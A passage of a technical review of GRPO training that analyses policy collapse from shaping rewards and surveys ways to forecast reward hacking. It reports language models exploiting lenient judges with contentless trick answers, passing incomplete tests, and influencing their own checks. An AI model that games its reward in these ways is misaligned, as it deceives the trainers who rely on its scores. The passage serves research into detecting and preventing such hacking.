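The collapsed policies visited few locations and mostly repeated the same action, as the name "dark room" suggests. Wang replayed each of the two 1.7-billion-parameter models for twelve episodes. The collapsed model visited 1.25 locations per episode and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 4.6 locations and 21% for the healthy model. The collapsed model's episodes lasted until the 50-step limit.

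Nothing Wang tried restored a collapsed policy. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did not recover in 120 further steps. In another run, Wang switched to mean-only normalization 70 steps after a check first found no successes, and all eleven later checks found none either. By then the predictions were perfect and every group failed, so neither reward provided much signal.

### What prevented the collapse

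Wang then changed one part of the 4-billion-parameter ALFWorld run at a time. A dash means that Wang reported no test on 140 games.

| Run | Average of last six training checks | Success on 140 games |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no prediction reward | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward, λ = 0.1, groups of 4 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| λ reduced to 0.03 | 0.0% | – |
| λ reduced to 0.01 | 1.0% | – |
| Groups of 8 | 2.6% | – |
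| Groups of 16 | 0.0% | – |
| Mean-only normalization | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| Mean-only normalization, no prediction reward | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| All-fail groups removed from the update | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward normalized separately, then capped | 31.2% | 27.9% |

The coefficient results match Proposition 1. The size of the magnified advantages was 7.3 at λ = 0.01, 9.1 at 0.03 and 7.2 at 0.1, so it did not grow in proportion to λ. The sweep cannot prove that the prediction reward caused these large advantages, because advantages dominated by the invalid-action penalty wouldn't change with λ either. The baseline is better evidence that the prediction reward was the cause, since it had the same penalty and normalization and didn't collapse.

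Four values give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, so small groups might have caused the collapse. Wang tested this by varying the group size while keeping the number of rollouts per step at 32. Success reached zero at step 85 with groups of four, step 135 with groups of eight and step 80 with groups of sixteen, so larger groups didn't consistently delay the collapse. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) derived a simplified model of training in which group size changes the noise in the average reward but, to a first approximation, not its trajectory. Wang's result is compatible with this, though the model doesn't include a shaping reward and the three collapse times come from one run each.

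Mean-only normalization is the most informative change because it removes only the division, and it completely prevented the collapse. The mean-only run without any prediction reward did at least as well, though, so in that setting the reward was harmless but not useful.

Removing the all-fail groups also prevented collapse, but it discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step. Wang calls this a partial rescue because the run averaged ten points below the baseline during training. On the 140-game test, the gap was only about two points, well within the margin of error, so the evidence that filtering does lasting damage is weak.

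In the last run in the table, Wang normalized the prediction reward separately and capped its contribution at 0.1. This run did worse than the mean-only run, even though its advantages were smaller (about 0.07 versus 0.098). Wang's explanation is that separate normalization keeps the advantages the same size even when the real differences in prediction almost disappear, whereas mean-only advantages shrink with those differences. A second seed matched its baseline in training but scored about nine points lower on 140 games.

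When Wang reduced the coefficient λ to zero over a long schedule, the run still collapsed, and its decline began while λ was about 0.068. A faster schedule that reached zero during the early gains avoided collapse and averaged 40.1%.

### Which training methods collapsed

If the division is responsible, other methods should collapse only if they also divide by the standard deviation of a group. Wang gave the same prediction reward to four of them:

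| Method | What it divides by | With the prediction reward | Own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Within-group standard deviation | 1.0% | 49.5% |
| GiGPO | Within-group standard deviation | 0.0% | none |
| RLOO | Nothing | 40.6% | 44.8% |
| PPO | No group statistic; uses a critic | 37.5% | none |
| REINFORCE++ | Standard deviation of the whole batch | 48.4% | 55.2% |

GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that adds comparisons between individual steps, ran at 19–34% success for about 45 steps and then fell to zero. Among the methods that didn't collapse, REINFORCE++ is the most informative because it still divides by a standard deviation. It computes that deviation over the whole batch, so successes in other groups can keep the divisor large when one group fails entirely. The gap between collapse and survival is large enough to trust, but the ranking of the surviving methods is unreliable because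 all of these figures come from single runs and small checks during training.

In WebShop, the failure occurs without groups in which every rollout scores zero. Such groups don't form there, because the task reward is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the purchase fits the request. With a catalogue of 1.18 million products, the run with the prediction reward kept up with its baseline for about 60 steps and was at zero from about step 105. With 1,000 products, it never exceeded 9.4%, while its baseline averaged 60.4%. Mean-only normalization raised the result with 1,000 products to 59.4%. Wang's explanation is that purchases in the same group often have similar scores, so the prediction reward can supply most of the spread even when the group hasn't failed completely.

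### The variance-trajectory criterion

Wang generalizes these results into a rule for judging a shaping reward. Under std normalization, a shaping reward is dangerous to the extent that it keeps varying within groups while its variation dominates the advantage. Its coefficient and the number of steps it rewards don't determine the danger by themselves. A shaping reward that varies a lot is tolerable if the reward for success or failure varies much more, and one that soon becomes constant within groups stops contributing to the advantage.

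This makes total reward variance an ambiguous warning sign. In the example at λ = 0.1, the standard deviation is only 0.026. With mean-only normalization, this would produce a tiny update, but with std normalization it produces a full-sized one that trains only prediction. To tell what the update trains the model to do, an operator needs to know the within-group spread of each reward term and the normalization setting.

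Wang tried three other rewards under std normalization. One rewarded the model for reporting confidence. The model soon reported high confidence every time, so the reward became constant. As the criterion predicts, the run didn't collapse.

The second reward function rewarded only improvements in prediction accuracy, so the reward would fall to zero if the model mastered prediction. Wang predicted that it would be safe. Accuracy levelled off at an average of 0.92 but kept fluctuating, so the reward kept varying and training progressed slowly. This reward would have met an earlier version of the criterion, which considered only the variance left at mastery. Wang then extended the criterion to the whole course of training.

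The third reward was for answering questions about earlier observations. Wang again expected the variance to disappear quickly, but accuracy climbed slowly from 0.65 to 0.95, so the criterion now predicted harm. The run still scored 44.3% on 140 games, compared with an average of 44.1% for three baseline runs.

The criterion therefore fits every collapse caused by a shaping reward in the study, but partly because Wang revised it during the study. It also sets no threshold for when a signal "dominates", and Wang's logs lack the figures needed to calculate one. Lasting variance is also not enough to cause collapse. The last two rewards and a random reward with matched variance all kept varying without destroying their runs, which is why Wang added hackability as a second factor.

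### Length penalties in groups that agree

A length penalty can create the same problem in mathematics training. On many problems, a model's rollouts are all correct or all wrong, so their rewards differ only because of length. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, used GRPO to train the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve problems in fewer tokens, and many of their runs ended with answers too short to contain the necessary reasoning.

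Lee and colleagues' analysis starts with two wrong answers of lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ and rewards of −βℓ₁ and −βℓ₂, where β is the size of the penalty. Each reward lies β|ℓ₁ − ℓ₂|/2 from the mean, which is also the population standard deviation. The advantages are then +1 for the shorter answer and −1 for the longer one, and β cancels just as λ does in Proposition 1. By this formula, the size of the advantage stays at 1 until the lengths are exactly equal, although they describe it as growing without limit when the lengths become similar. The advantage per token of length difference does grow, because a difference of one token earns the same ±1 as a difference of 1,000.

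They trained with groups of sixteen. All sixteen answers are wrong in 2.8% of groups if the model solves the problem 20% of the time, and almost never if it solves the problem 70% of the time. They therefore add a slower mechanism. In a mixed group, a longer wrong answer still scores slightly below a shorter one, which gives a weak but steady push towards brevity. With β = 0.01, two wrong answers whose lengths differ by half the maximum would differ in advantage by only about 0.01 in a mixed group, compared with 1 or more in an all-wrong group.

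Every run in their main comparison also gave correct answers a bonus for being short. Accuracy and average length on 500 test problems changed as follows, from a starting point of 88.8% and 5,553 tokens:

| Penalty on wrong answers, β | Step 600 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.0%, 3,937 tokens | 84.4%, 2,255 tokens |
| 0, second run | 80.6%, 1,634 tokens | 59.6%, 591 tokens |
| 0.01 | 76.0%, 1,598 tokens | 65.8%, 901 tokens |
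| 0.05 | 83.8%, 1,823 tokens | 61.8%, 991 tokens |
| 0.10 | 87.6%, 2,912 tokens | 66.2%, 1,453 tokens |

All three runs with a penalty collapsed, and the run with the smallest penalty collapsed first. This order is easier to explain if normalization cancels β than if the damage is proportional to β. But one of the two runs without a penalty on wrong answers also collapsed, so the three collapses are not strong evidence that the penalty is to blame. Across all their reward designs, Lee and colleagues count eight collapses out of eight with a continuous length signal on wrong answers and one out of six without. This contrast is more convincing, although those designs also differ in other ways.

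The printed reward formula casts more serious doubt on the explanation. It gives a wrong answer a reward of −β(1 − ℓ/L), where ℓ is the answer's length and L is the token limit, so longer wrong answers get higher rewards. When every answer in a group is wrong, normalization would then magnify a preference for long answers, but the explanation requires a preference for short ones. Either the formula contains a sign error or the proposed mechanism doesn't account for these three runs.

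The bonus for short correct answers may matter more. On a problem the model solves 95% of the time, all sixteen answers are correct in 44% of groups. Their rewards then differ only because of length, and normalization magnifies the bonus whatever its coefficient. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism for the collapse without a penalty. Their study independently supports the algebra, but its evidence about the cause is only suggestive, because they never trained with mean-only normalization to test whether dividing by the standard deviation caused any of these failures.

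### The case for dividing by the standard deviation

Std normalization also has a theoretical defence. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that it gives each prompt a suitable step size. Where the gradient changes quickly as the parameters move (high curvature), a long step can overshoot. For a simplified policy with pass/fail rewards, they prove that a prompt's curvature is at most proportional to p(1 − p), the variance of its reward at success rate p. Longer steps are therefore safer on prompts with little variance. Dividing by the standard deviation lengthens them, multiplying the gradient by 2 at a success rate of 0.5 and by about 7 at 0.02.

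They also prove that dividing by the standard deviation gives a better guarantee on the speed of learning, provided the standard deviation averages less than 0.4 over prompts and training steps. A prompt's standard deviation is at most 0.5 and is below 0.4 when the success rate is below 0.2 or above 0.8, so a training set with many easy or hard problems should meet the condition. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average fell to about 0.19.

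The proof assumes exact gradients and no interference between the gradients of different prompts. Ge and colleagues found that the second assumption roughly held at the start of training but failed later. In their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, std and mean-only normalization performed alike for the first 100 steps. By step 300, std normalization was ahead by about 3 points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, they found no measurable difference between the two methods across three seeds.

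These results don't contradict Proposition 1, because the reward spread in a pass/fail group comes entirely from the task. Ge and colleagues show that with pass/fail rewards, a prompt's gradient is at most proportional to its reward variance. After dividing by the standard deviation, the gradient is at most proportional to the standard deviation, so it still shrinks to zero as the rollouts' rewards become equal. But in an all-fail group with a shaping reward, the gradient and the standard deviation both shrink in proportion to λ, so the update stays the same size. Wang accepts that the division is useful when the variance reflects the task.

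They differ on whether std normalization helps in ordinary training. In Wang's ALFWorld runs without a prediction reward, mean-only normalization scored 57.9% on 140 games and std normalization scored 42.9%, the opposite of the result on school mathematics. The comparison uses one seed per setting, and the margins of error overlap slightly. Std normalization also magnifies ALFWorld's penalty for invalid actions whenever a whole group fails, so even Wang's baseline may have had a mild form of the problem. A run without the penalty would test this, but Wang doesn't report one.

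## What makes a reward hackable, and how that is measured before training

Testing Wang's second factor requires a definition of hackability and a way to measure it before a run fails.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It concerns a pair of reward functions, the proxy reward and the true reward, which measures what the designers want. Let J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under each. The pair is hackable if the set of possible policies contains two, π and π′, for which:

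J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it never lowers the true reward.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy reward that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy reward never leaves the owner worse off. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the value to the owner from 2 to 1.

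### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The two-room proxy is unhackable only if the robot never acts at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if either it or the true reward is the same for every policy, or if both rank all policies identically. The proof is short for policies that can pick a whole behaviour at random at the start of an episode. If the pair is unhackable, some policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Mixtures of these two policies cover every level of reward in between, so any third policy ties with one mixture on the proxy and with one on the true reward.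 If those mixtures differ, one halfway between them does better than the third policy on one reward and worse on the other, so the pair is hackable.

The result still holds for policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy or nearly deterministic. It assumes a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Language models sample their outputs, so they belong to the class of policies for which unhackable proxies are rare.

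The definition can't rank training runs because practically every proxy is hackable under it, whether or not the run later fails. It also treats a tiny loss the same as a total one and includes policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they cite experiments in which optimizing hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. They suggest that later work weight hackability by the probability of encountering the harmful policies during training.

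*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) uses a less strict definition that starts from a base policy. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy, and calls a proxy hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the base policy. This makes guarantees possible, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable in this sense. But the definition still only classifies a proxy as hackable or not, and the classification depends on the proxy's best policy, which a run of a few hundred steps may never reach. The base policy's true reward is also a low threshold. If true success climbs from 20% to 80% and then falls to 50% as the policy learns to exploit a loophole, the final policy is not reward hacking by this definition because it still beats the base policy.

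A forecast needs a measure that varies between runs. The measure should reflect whether the exploit earns more reward than an ordinary attempt, because training won't reinforce it otherwise. It should also reflect how often the current policy reaches the loophole, because training can reinforce only what the policy samples. It should also account for how fast training amplifies the exploit, because a run may end before a slowly growing exploit matters.

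### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine payoff and frequency in a measure they call exposure. They study mathematics training in which a language model acts as judge and compares each answer with a reference solution. Such judges sometimes accept answers with no mathematical content, such as stray symbols or a bare claim to be correct. The researchers took 14 known families of these trick answers and calculated:

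exposure = responses per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that belong to the family of trick answers. The false-positive rate is the share of 471 test problems on which the judge accepts a typical answer from the family. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded trick answers in the first training step, at 256 responses per step.

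Only 19 of the base policy's 174,760 responses belonged to any of the 14 families, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps in control runs without intervention. The researchers therefore raised propensity artificially by replacing some correct answers with trick answers in a short supervised phase. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these doses across three starting policies so that a family's dose didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted it. They then ran GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, including the three control runs.

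A family counted as exploited once wrong but accepted answers from it had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks. At least one family was exploited in 12 runs. The first family to be exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest propensity in 2.

A separate set of six runs tested exposure more directly. For each starting policy, the researchers seeded only two families and chose them so that exposure favoured one family while either propensity or the false-positive rate favoured the other. These are the three runs with the first random seed:

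| Run | Trick-answer family | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | First exploited at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | step 60 |
| 1 | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | never |
| 2 | C | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| 2 | D | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | step 50 |
| 3 | B | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
| 3 | E | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | never |

The family with the higher exposure was exploited first in these runs and in the three with the other seed. The judge treated family B the same way in runs 1 and 3, but the policy exploited it only in run 3, where it produced family B more than twice as often.

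Exposure's advantage looks smaller when the score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen exploited family ranks above a randomly chosen unexploited one. Within-run AUROC averaged 0.990 for exposure, 0.954 for the false-positive rate alone and 0.837 for propensity alone across the 12 runs. On the three judges that Lyu and colleagues held out to test transfer, exposure led the false-positive rate by only 0.017 (p = 0.066), which is weak evidence of any gain. The gap is small partly because many families are easy to rule out. For example, one held-out judge accepts essentially one kind of trick answer, so the false-positive rate alone ranks most families correctly. Identifying the first loophole is harder, and on the held-out judges exposure did so in all five runs with exploitation, compared with three for the false-positive rate.

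Predicting whether a run will be exploited at all is closer to forecasting failure. The researchers ranked the 33 seeded runs by highest exposure, which gave an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.815 for highest false-positive rate. The main source of error was problem difficulty. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, and families with exposures as high as 9.4 were never exploited on easy ones.

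Group comparison helps explain this. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of responses, std normalization gives each accepted response an advantage of:

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Judges that were easy to fool accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems and 64% on easy ones, giving each accepted response an advantage of about 1.9 and 0.7, respectively. An accepted trick answer is therefore reinforced much more strongly when genuine successes are rare. With mean-only normalization, the advantages would be about 0.8 and 0.36, so most of the gap would remain. The mix of sources also differed between hard and easy problems, but the acceptance gap persisted within a single source.

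Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that accounts for difficulty:

propensity × (false-positive rate − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

Here q₀ is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. Training reinforces a trick answer only if the judge accepts it more often than q₀. The denominator is the standard deviation of a pass/fail reward, so the score combines the reward from a loophole with the spread of rewards. Using this score raised AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993 on the 24 runs with the four main judges. The result is reported as a secondary analysis, and the score has not yet been tested as a forecast of whether a run fails.

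Exposure also gives a rough date. Across the first exploitations, the step was close to inversely proportional to exposure:

log(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × log(exposure)

An exposure of 3.33 predicts that an exploit will appear at step 82, with a 90% window from step 44 to step 153, and the exploit in run 1 appeared at step 60. In all nine later cases where the exploited family was correctly predicted, the exploit appeared within its window. However, the windows are wide, and the exploits in the six two-family runs all appeared earlier than the central estimate. These exploits grew faster than those in the main runs, which a measure taken only at the start can't capture.

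Changes during training also limit what exposure can predict after the first exploit. In four two-family runs, the slower family had the higher false-positive rate, and in three of them it later replaced the faster family. Once the first exploit fills most groups, its reward no longer exceeds the group average, and an exploit that the judge accepts more often can become more common.

To test whether the exposure ranking still works after a loophole is blocked, the researchers repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one family. In three of them, exposure correctly predicted which family would dominate next. In the fourth, the predicted family never grew. The judge accepted it only 30% of the time, barely above the 26% rate for ordinary answers.

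### SimHack's simulated onset

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) forecast when hacking will become dominant. They define onset (t₅₀) as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. Their tasks are programming problems with one of two known loopholes. In one setting the model can influence how its solution is checked, and in the other a program can earn full reward by fitting only the visible examples.

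The method simulates a training run without updating a language model. It needs a few completed reference runs, rollouts from the new starting policy, and the planned recipe, meaning the order of prompts, the number of rollouts per prompt and the learning rate. A detector labels every rollout as correct, a hack or other. The simulation then works as follows:

1. For each prompt, estimate the starting probabilities of the three outcomes.
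2. Select prompts in the planned order and draw random outcomes from their probabilities.
3. Convert the rewards into advantages with std normalization.
4. Use those advantages to change the outcome probabilities, both for the sampled prompts and for the others.
5. Repeat to the end of the run, then simulate the whole run again to obtain a range of onset dates.

The reference runs determine the fourth step. For each prompt and behaviour, Deng and colleagues keep track of Δ, the change in log-odds since the start. Leaving out a term that smooths the updates, the rule is:

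Δ_next = (1 + ηA)Δ + ηb

The learning rate determines η. The term A describes how the sampled rollouts strengthen or weaken earlier changes, and b describes the new changes they cause. Both depend on links the model has learned between prompts, so a hack on one programming problem can make hacks on others more likely.

In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator on ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then predicted eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model and compared the predictions with ten real runs of each. As a benchmark, they also estimated each recipe's onset from five of its own runs:

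| Forecast | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

A simulation can be more accurate than real runs because onset varies a lot from run to run, which makes the median of five runs noisy. For one slow-learning recipe, both methods had zero error, probably because none of its runs reached onset and the researchers assign the final step to such runs. Without this recipe, the errors are 12.9% for the simulation and 26.9% for the real runs, so the comparison changes little.

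All eight recipes started from the same policy, so their initial hack rate was the same and couldn't have ranked them. The ranking came from the recipe and the learned dynamics. This is good evidence that the amplification rate matters, but eight recipes from one programming environment are a small sample. The study also doesn't compare its forecast with a simpler one, such as a regression on learning rate and number of rollouts.

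The researchers used the simulator to choose four prompt orders from a hand-designed set. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. The whole set was already designed to delay hacking, and the researchers didn't train on the rejected orders, so it's unclear how much of the delay came from choosing with the simulator.

The compute saved depends on how many recipes the operator wants to compare. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so the operator would have to avoid about three of the larger runs to make up for them. This excludes the sampling needed to estimate the starting probabilities, which took 1,024 rollouts for each of 992 prompts, or about a million in total, compared with around 50,000 in a typical run of the larger model. One estimate can be reused for every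 recipe that starts from the same policy.

### The sign of the hack mass

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, measure which way the next update will push hacks that the policy already produces. They use two checks, a cheap one that provides the training reward and a stronger one that is supposed to be too expensive to run on everything. A hack is a rollout that passes the cheap check and fails the strong one. For a group of K rollouts, the hack mass is the sum of the hacks' advantages divided by K:

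J = Σ over groups of (1/K) Σ over hacks of Aᵢ

A positive J means the update reinforces hacks on balance, and a negative J means it discourages them. In a group of eight with four hacks and four honest failures, std normalization gives each hack an advantage of 0.935, so the group contributes 4 × 0.935 / 8 = 0.468 to J. If the trainer audits all four hacks and replaces their reward with a penalty as far below the failure reward as the original reward was above it, every advantage changes sign and the contribution becomes −0.468.

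Li and colleagues used J to compare ways of spending a limited audit budget. They started from policies that were already hacking in about 25% of rollouts, computed J for each audit plan on a fixed panel of about 1,000 prompts, and then trained for 40 steps. They predicted that fewer than 2% of late rollouts would be hacks if J was negative, and at least 10% if it was positive. The prediction held in 33 of 39 runs. They had recorded 16 of the 39 predictions before the runs began, and 13 of those 16 held.

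The three recorded prediction errors were small. Two runs predicted to drop below 2% hacking ended at 2.19% and 3.44%, and one predicted to stay above 10% ended at 7.9%. But when the researchers continued that last run, hacking rose to 40.5%, although the sign now predicted less than 10%.

The size of J is a poor guide to how much hacking will occur. In one pilot, the researchers adjusted the audits during training to make J as negative as possible. J was more negative than under their standard plan throughout, but late hacking was higher, at 47.8% compared with 31.3%. J adds up advantages but leaves out the gradients they multiply, so two updates with the same J can change the policy in different ways.

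The paper notes that it did not compare these forecasts with a simple baseline. Some plans, such as auditing nothing, have an obvious expected outcome, so 33 correct predictions out of 39 overstate how much J adds. The method also can't predict new hacks. If the panel contains no hacks, J is zero, even when the reward has a large loophole that the policy hasn't found yet.

### Estimating hacks too rare to observe

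An exploit with a probability of one in a million would probably not appear in a few thousand test rollouts, but it might appear during a long training run. EleutherAI, an AI research group, tried to measure such probabilities with importance sampling. This technique draws examples from a distribution where the rare event is common, then reduces each example's weight to correct for the oversampling.

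The researchers first trained a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning attached. They let this copy, the donor, write reasoning of its own, and they used the opening words of that reasoning to start the original model's answer. If the answer was an exploit, they weighted it by:

probability of the opening under the original model / probability under the donor

An opening that is 1,000 times more likely under the donor therefore counts for one thousandth. They call the method reasoning interpolation. To test it, they took a 20-billion-parameter model through supervised training on programming exploits and compared the estimates with exploit rates they measured by ordinary sampling:

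| Training checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. It got close to the true value only after exploits had become common enough to count directly, and by checkpoint 100 it exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability. A very low estimate is therefore not enough to show that a run is safe.

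At checkpoint 15, the reasoning in 62.5% of exploits contained no words about exploiting or cheating, compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. Most early exploits seem to have been accidents that followed ordinary reasoning, which may be why openings about deliberate cheating missed them.

The trend in the estimates did better. Its slope over the first few checkpoints alone perfectly separated 6 cases in which an exploit type later exceeded a 10% rate from 10 in which it didn't. But as EleutherAI itself points out, at least 8 of the 10 came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the task was mostly to tell them apart from a model that had. The experiment also used supervised training throughout, so it provides no direct evidence about policy-gradient runs.

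### Testing what the policy knows about its reward

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) ask in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* whether a model learns how its reward can be exploited before it regularly exploits it. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same collection of programs that passed those tests but failed the complete set. They asked it whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept the program and what would let it pass. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. A checkpoint's score is the share of programs for which all three answers earned at least 4.

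The score passed 0.35 near step 124. Sustained hacking, which the researchers define as hacking in at least 25% of rollouts in two consecutive checks, began near step 164. The 40-step gap depends partly on the choice of 0.35, which they call a descriptive threshold, but they report the same order of events for nearby thresholds.

They also tested whether the score helps predict later hacking once the current hack rate is known, using 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of rollouts were hacks, the average hack rate 20 steps later was 5% for low scores, 18% for middling scores and 37% for high scores. This is useful evidence because an operator watching only behaviour would see little difference between these checkpoints. But the comparison doesn't control for the training step. The score and hacking both rise during training, so the score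 may predict hacking partly because it reflects how far the run has progressed.

A model with a high score may rarely hack if its reward has no open loophole. At step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of the model to the complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, while the score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the flawed tests 80 steps later, hacking rose to 25% in 22 steps. The score also stayed at 0.73 in a copy trained with all three loopholes blocked. The score seems to measure an ability that persists whether or not the reward currently favors using it, so forecasting hacking also requires knowing whether a loophole is open.

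This test is better suited to monitoring during training than to planning, because the published evidence is about how the score changes over a run. An operator could still ask the same questions before the first update.

### What each method must know in advance

| Method | What the operator needs | Prior knowledge of the loophole | Earliest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Samples from the starting policy and access to the judge | A list of exploits to look for | Before training |
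| SimHack | Reference runs and labelled rollouts from the starting policy | A detector for the exploit | Before training |
| Hack mass | A policy that already hacks and a stronger check | No list, if the stronger check catches the exploit | Before continuing a run |
| Reasoning interpolation | A donor model and early checkpoints | Examples of the exploit | After the first few checkpoints |
| Questions about the proxy | Checkpoints, flawed solutions and models to grade the answers | Examples that pass the proxy and fail the task | Tested only during training |

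A low reading from most of these methods means only that the listed exploits look unlikely to spread. Exposure could be low for all 14 families while the policy finds an exploit outside them. SimHack would count an unfamiliar exploit as "other" if its detector missed it. EleutherAI tested exploit types that the monitored model hadn't trained on, but the donor had trained on them, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works without examples.

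The hack mass depends least on a list of known exploits, because a stronger check can reveal exploits that nobody had described. It does depend on the quality of that check, which Li and colleagues assume is reliable, and they warn that training could push the policy toward any exploits the check misses. An operator who could run a reliable check on every rollout could use it as the reward, so the method is most useful when running the check is practical for a panel of 1,000 prompts but not for every rollout.

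All five methods also require classifying each answer as an exploit or an honest attempt. This is easy when a worthless answer gets full marks. It is much harder for Wang's prediction reward, because a single accurate prediction is not a hack and the exploit becomes visible only over many steps.

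## Testing variance and hackability together

Wang claims that a shaping reward makes a policy collapse only when the reward keeps varying within groups and the policy can exploit it. Wang based this claim on experiments, not a derivation, but a short calculation gives some reason to expect the two conditions to work together.

### Why the two might combine

Suppose training multiplies the probability of each output y by exp(t × r(y)), where r(y) is the output's reward and t is the amount of optimization so far. If the starting probabilities are π₀(y), then:

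π_t(y) = π₀(y) exp(t r(y)) / Z_t

Z_t makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives:

d log π_t(y) / dt = r(y) − E[r]

E[r] is the current average reward, so the right-hand side is the advantage under mean-only normalization. Now let h(y) be any trait that can be scored for each output, such as its length or whether it honestly solves the task. The average of h changes at this rate:

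dE[h]/dt = Cov(h, r) = correlation(h, r) × SD(h) × SD(r)

SD is the standard deviation. A larger spread in reward makes the trait change faster, and the correlation determines whether it becomes more or less common. Hackability affects the correlation, because an exploit can weaken or reverse the link between reward and honest success.

Biologists use the same relationship, the Price equation, to describe how selection changes a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to repeated GRPO updates. The researchers constructed a trait that wasn't part of the reward function but correlated with the rewarded quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. If no output displayed the trait, it couldn't change. The researchers added up the predicted changes over successive updates, so the experiment tests whether the equation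 accounts for the observed change more than whether it can forecast change far in advance.

The correlation can change sign during a run. Suppose 20% of a policy's outputs are honest successes with a reward of 1, 10% are exploits with a reward of 1.2, and 70% are failures with a reward of 0. The formula gives:

| t | Honest successes | Exploits | Average reward | Reward variance | Correlation of honest success with reward |
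|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 0.32 | 0.242 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 34.5% | 21.1% | 0.60 | 0.291 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 45.1% | 33.6% | 0.85 | 0.205 | 0.29 |
| 2.96 | 48.0% | 43.4% | 1.00 | 0.104 | 0 |
| 5 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 1.10 | 0.022 | −0.60 |
| 10 | 21.3% | 78.7% | 1.16 | 0.007 | −1.00 |

At first, honest successes and exploits both replace failures. The honest share grows at a rate equal to that share times (1 − average reward), so it stops growing when the average reward reaches 1. This happens when 0.02 × exp(1.2t) = 0.7, or t ≈ 2.96. After that, honest successes have below-average reward and become rarer, although their reward hasn't changed.

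Reward variance alone isn't enough to identify this turning point. A policy with 88% honest successes and no exploits has the same variance of about 0.10, but its honest share is still rising. Starting variance can also rank runs in the wrong order. If exploits start at 0.1% of outputs instead of 10%, with failures replacing the rest, the honest share rises to 98% before it turns at t ≈ 6.9. That policy has better prospects than the one in the table, but its starting variance is lower, at 0.16 compared with 0.24.

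Std normalization divides the rate of change by SD(r), leaving correlation × SD(h). For a single prompt, the policy passes through the same mixtures at a different speed. The division roughly doubles the speed at the start and multiplies it by 7 at t = 5 and by 12 at t = 10, so it accelerates the later decline in honest success much more than the early rise. Total reward variance no longer determines the speed unless it is zero, so it matters more which trait the reward differences reflect.

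A KL penalty can stop the process early. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy is the one at t = 1/β. In this example, a weight of 0.34 would stop training near the peak, while 0.1 would let honest success fall to 21%.

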